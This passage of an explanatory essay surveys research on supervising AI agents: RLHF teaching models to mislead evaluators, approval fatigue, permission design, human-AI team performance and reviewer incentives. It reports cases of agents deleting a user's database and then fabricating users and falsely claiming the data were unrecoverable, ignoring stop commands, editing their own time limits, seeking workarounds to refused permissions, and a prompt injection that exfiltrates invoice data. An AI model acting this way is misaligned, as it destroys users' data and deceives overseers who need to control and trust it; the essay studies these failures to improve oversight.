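Convincing errors are also harder for users to spot, and training may make errors more convincing. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters approve a wrong answer because it sounds right, the training rewards that answer as if it were correct.

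Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Evaluators judged the models' work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on the reading questions and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on the programs.

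The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the researchers had rewarded that model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. On the reading questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less.

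The reading result has since drawn serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model that predicted the ratings was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The model in training received passages cut so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so it could learn to be persuasive but had little chance to learn to be right. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot read everything.

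Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model. This time, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and they found no sign that the model was learning to get higher ratings for worse answers. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the original training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

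Chandna and colleagues question whether ordinary training produces such misleading models. Their criticism does not undermine the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these particular models, even with the same time limits and at least as much effort. They also accept the general danger, and note that commercial models have already learned to mislead people when companies trained them on user feedback. A model can more easily win approval from a user who has less time or knows less about the subject than a paid evaluator. Nobody has measured how much more easily, because Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different skill.

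## What does supervising an agent demand, and what makes it feasible?

The evaluators in that experiment had a single finished answer or program to judge. Someone who hands a task to an agent has to judge its plan and its actions as well as the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a coding agent may run commands, open files and install software, and that the effects may never appear in the code it delivers. If the bicycle repair shop owner's agent tested the reminder emails by sending one to every customer in the diary, the finished code would look the same as if it had sent none.

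Agents also produce far too much for users to read. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The agents took about 2 million actions in response to 229,000 requests, or roughly nine per request. In sessions with Claude Code, which made up most of the data, the median response took about 20 seconds, though one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. Even small jobs can leave long records. The five agents' exchange about presidents' birthplaces would take a user about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

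### One task, from goal to result

Passi and Singh describe how the fruit-fly laboratory tested agents on another routine analysis. The goal was to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The plan has five steps:

1. Take the position of the leg's tip in each video frame from the tracking software.
2. Convert the positions into speeds.
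3. Smooth the speeds, because the raw values jump around.
4. Label the leg as swinging when its speed is above a cut-off, and as standing when it is below.
5. Keep only the labels from periods when the fly is walking, which a second file records, since a grooming fly moves its legs too.

The execution can go wrong at a point the plan doesn't mention. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language scientists use, numbers them from one. If the agent passes frame numbers from one to the other without adjusting them, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs without an error and the graph looks plausible.

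The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, can check this kind of analysis in a few seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plots the two leg tips and looks at whether one line rises as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. He needs to know how flies walk, but he doesn't need to read the code. The check would miss the numbering error, though, because the two lines would still alternate.

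Shortcuts can be just as hard to see, as with the agent that let one fly stand in for the whole group. Passi and Singh give another example from the company Sakana AI, whose "AI Scientist" runs whole research projects by itself. Its developers had set a time limit for experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, which a finished table of results would not show.

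### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh divide overseeing agents into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. An auditor can take her time and knows the outcome, but she may be too late to prevent harm. The evidence is also scattered across plans, logs and the output of other software. Passi and Singh advise against relying on the agent's own explanation of its actions, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

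Monitoring can stop a mistake before it spreads. But users face the same large volume of information as in auditing, with less time to read it, and the agent may change its plan while they are still trying to understand the old one. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing users a few signs of trouble, like Ryo's two lines, instead of a scrolling record of everything.

Steering covers both limits (which files the agent may open, how much it may spend) and guidance (instructions, examples, partial solutions). It can prevent mistakes that someone would otherwise have to find later, but it requires the user to foresee what might go wrong. People in the laboratory argued about how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent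 did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. The shop owner would have no objection to giving the agent a solution, but she doesn't have one.

### What developers do

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often steered and audited their agents but rarely monitored them. Many broke their work into small pieces that they could test separately, which left little to watch during each run. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Reviews were slow because an agent fixing one problem might also change something else, so the developer had to reread everything.

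The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They trusted passing tests, treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, and trusted it on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Even experienced programmers can be in much the same position as the shop owner when they work outside their specialism.

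Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with agents and then analysed 102 Reddit discussions. They found that developers often don't monitor an agent at all while it works. Some plan the next task, and one watches YouTube. Many put their effort into planning before the agent starts. They list what the agent should and must not do, and one writes a "change contract" that names the files the agent may touch and the behaviour to expect. Others have a second AI model criticise the plan. Some say a good plan lets agents run for days without supervision. These are enthusiasts' anecdotes, though, and most of the discussions came from forums devoted to coding agents.

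In 41 per cent of the real coding sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data, agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer kept. That share rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3 per cent of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. Users interrupted it in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back afterwards in another 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code.

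So these users took an active part, but they could only push back against problems they had noticed. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Different kinds of project may explain part of this gap. The developers had also chosen to publish their sessions, so they are probably keener on agents than most developers.

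Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they switch from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), which a user without technical knowledge can't do.

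The two datasets differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, which surprised them. The difference may come from the users, the period studied or how each team classified the agent's stops.

### Approval fatigue

The most common safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

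Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding exercise. At some point, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 943 commands that either the tester or the check stopped, the check alone stopped 800 and the tester alone stopped 6.

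The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automated check the default, and it reported no false-alarm rates for the experiment. Even so, a safeguard that lets through six in seven clearly dangerous commands is poor.

Supervising an agent is difficult partly because many approval prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever is inside that script. A programmer can open the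 script and read it, but a user who can't read code has to guess what it does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

### Tasks, operations and outcomes

More careful reading would not have prevented every failure. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) retells the case of Lemkin, an investor who was using Replit's coding agent to build a prototype on top of a database of contacts. He set limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent falsely said no.

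Huang argues that people approve work at one level while the harm appears at another. Lemkin authorised the task of building something with a database. The software's permissions covered operations, such as running a command or changing a file. The harm was an outcome that nobody had authorised. Huang writes that a record could show 47 approvals without showing what they would lead to. Similarly, Amazon's engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised its decision to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

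Lemkin's case supports this argument only in part. Deleting the records was dangerous by itself, so software that blocked deletions could have prevented the loss without knowing anything about his goals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name is ordinary, so the request looks wrong only to someone who remembers how the agent made the file.

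Huang suggests a strict test, based on a proposal by Google DeepMind. A user who can't formally specify the expected outcome has given the agent a licence instead of a task. By this standard, the shop owner and almost everyone else who uses an agent have granted a licence. The practical question is how to narrow that licence.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

Users might pay more attention if agents asked them less often and about things they can judge. Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. A plan is in ordinary language and usually covers a whole piece of work, so it is worth reading. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds rather than because they have caught an error, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it.

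*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) looked at posts by people who use OpenClaw, an agent for everyday jobs such as email. Checks before or after a run took little effort, while prompts during a run annoyed users who had already asked for the action. One user's only rule for an outreach campaign was that nothing gets sent without a human. This checkpoint works well for someone without technical skills, because anyone can read an email before it goes out. For longer projects, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the user and the agent agree in advance on when the agent should check in, such as when it finishes an outline or meets an ambiguous case.

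An automated check can handle routine approvals without any expertise from the user, which makes it one of the most useful remedies for a beginner. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The blogger Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

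When an agent does have to ask the user, the wording of the request matters. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. The first prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but stated their combined consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor.

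| What the prompt showed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval multiplies the odds by | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, because the groups were so small that the data are also compatible with no effect. When the problem depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two prompts. The volunteers saw far more bad requests than a real user would, and each session lasted only about 20 minutes, so approval fatigue had little time to set in.

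Users need no programming knowledge to understand a statement of consequences, but the statement has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues wrote correct statements for the experiment. When they tested the software meant to find such problems, it detected 89.2 per cent of them. The user must also have stated the restriction, which the shop owner didn't do for her customer list.

### Limits that the software enforces

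An agent may not keep following an instruction given in a prompt. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk. She sent several commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she shut the program down by hand. A permission setting enforced by separate software would have kept working even after the agent lost the instruction.

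People without technical training can set such limits if the choices are in terms they understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on an automated review. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

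The rules worked worst. Their block rate for overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of approval one by one, and 14.5 points lower than that of the automated review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the actions they should have refused. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through. Yan compared three complete designs, so the study can't show why the people with rules approved more than those who saw every action. But it suggests that a non-expert should use "never" wherever she can accept that restriction.

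A broad "allow" risks granting an agent too much access. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. The paper tested ConLeash, a system that restricts each such permission to a particular boundary, so a careless click grants less access.

Limits also have gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for a workaround when a user refuses permission, and that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task requires. If the shop owner forbids her agent to email customers, it might text them instead. Developers can close some of these gaps with a change contract, but to write one, the shop owner would have to know which files matter.

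### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

A fixed set of permissions can't suit every task. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that learns from a developer's decisions when to ask.

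Hedwig separates hard constraints from softer guidance. Ordinary software enforces the hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", whatever the AI model proposes. Guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, goes into the model's instructions when relevant. For everything else, a statistical formula scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it concerns security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig acts silently, acts and reports it in a short line, or stops and asks. Three refusals for one file make it more cautious there, while five approvals of changes to another file make it ask less.

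In a small test, Hedwig and Claude Code each completed two programming tasks that involved 11 changes. An AI judge decided that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four of them. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four and nothing else. For a more permissive developer, the judge decided that no questions were necessary, but Hedwig still asked four. Because the developers were invented, the test shows that the mechanism works but not that it helps people.

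Hedwig's reliance on past approvals could cause trouble. In the test, a 90 per cent approval rate was enough for it to infer that a developer wanted fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to get on with the work, so software shouldn't treat it as a preference. An agent like Hedwig could learn from a tired developer that it no longer needs to ask. Shukla and colleagues let developers withdraw a permission and tighten the limits again, but a beginner would find it hard to know when, and her approvals are weak evidence that the agent's work was safe. She would benefit more from the hard constraints, provided someone helped her choose them.

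### Actions that users can undo

Mistakes matter less when users can reverse them. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions from its business customers, only 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An AI model classified each action on its own, so it may have missed harm that built up over several steps. But the figure suggests that users could save most of their attention for a small share of what agents do, for example by having agents ask for approval only before irreversible actions.

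*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. This would help non-experts a great deal, because "you can't undo this" needs no technical explanation. But the warning has to come from a reliable source. Lemkin's agent told him his data couldn't be recovered when they could.

The shop owner can ask for a daily backup and have the agent work on a copy of her site. She should try restoring the backup once before she depends on it. These steps protect her against deleted bookings but not against a leak.

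### Failures that users can see

Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that users typically catch errors only by inspecting the work. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also noticed indirect signs, and became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for many turns. A beginner can notice a long delay too, but has less idea of what is normal.

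Passi and Singh think that different users need different information. An expert on a high-stakes task may want a detailed record of every action, while a novice may need automatic alerts and simple summaries. They also suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. However, Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

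An agent can also do the work in a form that people can check. Ryo liked the fixed cut-off for leg speed partly because he could see it as a line on the graph. A trained classifier might also have given valid labels, but the reason for each one would have been harder for him to see. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) applied a similar idea to office work. Its agent, PISTA, divides a job into steps and records each decision in the spreadsheet's cells. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed, and they could change course partway through the job. They still had to understand the spreadsheet well enough to recognise a bad decision.

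The shop owner could ask her agent for a page that lists every kind of information the site stores, who is supposed to see it, and a web address for testing each one. She could then open the addresses on a friend's phone without logging in. If the customer list appeared, she would know that something was wrong. If it didn't, she would know only that those addresses didn't expose it, and a programmer might still find another way in.

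### Making people think before they approve

Some designers deliberately slow the user down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the makers of agents should treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They propose that users write down their own view before they see the agent's, so that the agent's view influences them less. They also want agents to ask questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. For ordinary work, the agent would finish a logical unit and present all the changes together, so that the user could judge them as a whole.

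Mitchell and colleagues base these ideas on research into other kinds of automation and decision aids. They did not test the ideas on people who supervise agents, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Users can also start clicking through a question without thinking if it appears too often.

Such questions could still help a beginner. Before the agent starts, the shop owner could write down what a stranger, a customer and she should each be able to see. When the agent asks to publish the site, she might answer the question about assumptions with "that the login check works on every page". She can't confirm this, but she can now ask a web developer a precise question, which the developer could answer much faster than they could do a full review.

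Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their programme. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise as they happen. The second is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training models on the approval of exhausted overseers could weaken oversight further. The third is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but say that no interface can make up for an overseer who is exhausted or lacks the skills.

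Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose changes to how organisations manage the work. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding people for how much work they approve. They could plant known errors in an agent's output, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. A sudden drop in the time people spend on each review would be another warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge employees' performance.

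Most of these measures require an organisation with several people, including someone who knows what a good review looks like. The shop owner can take a break, but she can't surprise herself with planted errors or hand the work to a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. The owner is the only person who can reject the work, and she wants the site online before the spring rush.

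## Does adding a less capable human improve the result?

The owner wants the site online, so she may approve work she should reject. But an overseer without that motive can also do harm by rejecting good work. If an AI is right more often than the person checking it, some of that person's corrections will replace good answers with bad ones. In the medical study with the public, for example, people who consulted an AI model chose the right course of action less often than the model did by itself.

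*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so they did not show human-AI synergy, meaning a better result together than either achieves alone.

The experiments measured different things, so the researchers converted 370 results to a common scale called Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, slightly corrected for small samples. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.64 means an average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

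The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

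| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This judgement mattered greatly because a person made the final decision in almost all the experiments.

People who did little better than guessing on the hotel reviews could still, in principle, have improved the result. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, an overseer who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 88 per cent, because at least one of them would have been right that often. Always deferring to the AI would have scored 73 per cent, but the participants overruled it often enough to score less than that.

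### The 2026 update

Most of these experiments tested older systems. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that many were simple classifiers and that the average may not describe work with current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, following rules the researchers registered in advance, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear.

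The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Across their 171 results, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to −0.20.

About 94 per cent of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor predictor of the result in any particular job. The scale also does not distinguish between gains in speed, accuracy and creativity. Small experiments tended to report larger improvements over people alone, which could mean that small studies with disappointing results are missing.

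The automated method could have made mistakes too. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves as a sanity check. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong numbers in its sample of 30. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it probably has few experiments with the strongest models of late 2026.

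Neither analysis fits the bicycle repair shop owner very well. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, and she could not have built a booking site on her own. It also found that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something open-ended (g = 0.19). Her website is an open-ended task, but only 34 results came from such tasks, and the true average effect could easily be zero.

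### Dividing the work

In most of the 2024 experiments that involved a choice, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and then the person picked an answer. A team can instead give each partner the parts it does better. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. But the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could have been due to chance.

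Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment to study how to divide work between people and AI. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people, who could also see the AI's prediction. Once the work was divided this way, showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

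Radiologists had similar trouble using an AI's opinion. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises an experiment by Moehring and others with hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, yet those who could consult it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same evidence, so its agreement wasn't a fully independent second opinion. Moehring therefore thinks a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the doctor doesn't have, can sometimes be more useful.

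Splitting work by the AI's confidence is reliable only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The coding agent may be quite sure of a page that shows strangers the customer list. The owner could divide the work by subject instead. She would set the repair times and prices and judge whether customers can follow the booking form, while somebody else, or suitable software, checks who can read the database. This uses what she knows without asking her to overrule the agent on code.

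### When lower accuracy is worth it

The experiments mostly compare average performance, which weights every mistake equally. An overseer who lowers average performance can still be worth having if she prevents the serious mistakes.

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers and 98 per cent of them are right. Its overseer catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct answers. These numbers are invented, and they make her more selective than the programmers, tutors and other overseers whose rates researchers have measured. She fixes the errors she catches, but replaces the correct answers she rejects with wrong ones. A missed error does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

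| | AI alone | AI with overseer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 200 | 120 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 0 | 490 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 93.9% |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 6,490 |

The human reviewer triples the number of wrong answers, from 200 to 610, because she catches 80 errors but wrongly rejects 490 of the 9,800 correct answers. She still cuts the total cost of mistakes by about a third. Leaving aside her wages, she is worth having whenever a missed error costs more than about six times as much as a wrongful rejection.

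The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the AI's error rate, h the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and L the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a wrongful rejection. The overseer reduces the total cost if

L × p × h > (1 − p) × f

To raise accuracy, she has to pass this test with L equal to 1. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, her hit rate must be more than 49 times her false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 40 per cent, she could wrongly reject only about 8 in every 1,000 correct answers. Hardly anyone could do that, so it isn't surprising that people tend to lower the accuracy of an AI that is better than they are.

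The assumption about rejections is also harsher than necessary. If the overseer's rejection only triggers a second review, and that review always restores a correct answer, her false alarms introduce no errors. Accuracy then rises to 98.8 per cent, and her 490 false alarms lead only to 490 extra reviews. A shop owner who delays the launch and pays a developer to check one page does much less damage than one who tells the agent to rewrite the page.

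But the calculation assumes that she catches 40 per cent of the serious errors. If she catches only minor ones, such as misplaced buttons, the 80 she catches may not make up for the 490 answers she spoils.

A better AI also makes the same overseer less useful. If it is right 99.8 per cent of the time, the 10,000 answers contain 20 errors. She catches 8 of them but wrongly rejects 499 correct answers, so the total loss is 1,000 without her and 1,099 with her. For her to be worth having again, she would have to reject fewer correct answers, or a missed error would have to be more than about 62 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

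### Paying for vigilance

The analysis so far has held the overseer's hit rate constant, however rare the errors are. In practice, she has less reason to look for errors as they become rarer. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that an employer who wants careful review must pay more for it as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li derive the result as a special case of a more general theorem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

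The employer in their model can't see how carefully a reviewer works, only whether the final result is right. The AI errs with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e finds an error with probability q(e), and the effort costs her c(e) in time and tedium. The final result is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so it is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

If she earns R for each correct result, she expects to gain R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e). A little more effort raises her expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and her cost by c′(e), where q′ and c′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. She stops where the two are equal, so to keep her at a given level of effort the employer must pay

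R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

Since p is in the denominator, the necessary pay per correct result grows in proportion as errors become rarer.

A simpler version with invented numbers gives a sense of the scale. A reviewer can either approve everything unread, or check each result carefully and catch 80 per cent of errors. She values the effort of a careful check at £1. If the AI errs in 5 per cent of results, checking one raises the chance that it ends up correct by 4 percentage points. She will bother only if 4 per cent of her pay per correct result is worth at least £1, so the employer has to offer £25. Now the errors become ten times rarer:

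| | AI errs in 5% | AI errs in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed per correct result | £25 | £250 |
| Total pay for 1,000 results | £24,750 | £249,750 |
| Errors caught in 1,000 results | 40 | 4 |
| Pay per error caught | about £620 | about £62,000 |

The pay rises tenfold and the number of errors caught falls to a tenth, so each caught error costs a hundred times as much. The reviewer's effort is worth only £1,000 in either case, so most of her pay doesn't compensate her for it. She would collect nearly all of her pay even if she approved everything unread, because the AI is usually right.

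Fines would be much cheaper. With the more reliable AI, the employer could pay £1.25 per result and deduct £250 for each missed error. A careful reviewer would miss about one error in every 1,000 results, so she would keep £1,000 for reviewing them, just enough to cover her effort. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error costs them the pay for 200 results, and Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't be negative. They prove that under this assumption no scheme based only on accuracy solves the problem. More elaborate schemes might slow the rise in pay, but pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

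Even where a person and an AI together would give the best results, firms might rationally choose another arrangement, according to a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They might put off adopting a better AI, use it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI whose weaknesses are predictable. In the example, suppose the more reliable AI's errors all fall in one tenth of the results, and the reviewer can tell which tenth. The error rate there is 5 per cent, so £25 per correct result is enough again, and she can leave the other nine tenths unchecked.

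Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues do for a different reason, and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If the employer plants an error in 1 result out of 20, a careful reviewer earns the bonus on 4 per cent of results. A bonus of £25 makes checking worthwhile for her and costs the employer an average of £1 per result, however reliable the AI is. The employer must know the right answer for every planted error. The errors also have to look like the AI's own, because planting typing mistakes would only teach reviewers to look for typing mistakes. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data by assuming that reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts, so it still needs a trial with real reviewers.

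The model leaves out pride in one's work and fear of blame, which keep many people careful without a bonus. It does show that a reviewer may pay less attention to a better AI because she has worked out that checking is no longer worth the effort, rather than because of automation bias.

The shop owner has no employer whose work she could shirk, but the same arithmetic applies to her. If a fault would cost her £10,000, an evening of testing is worth £400 to her when it has a 4 per cent chance of finding the fault, but only £40 when the chance is 0.4 per cent. At £40, she might reasonably spend the evening repairing a bicycle instead.

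### Overrating a better AI

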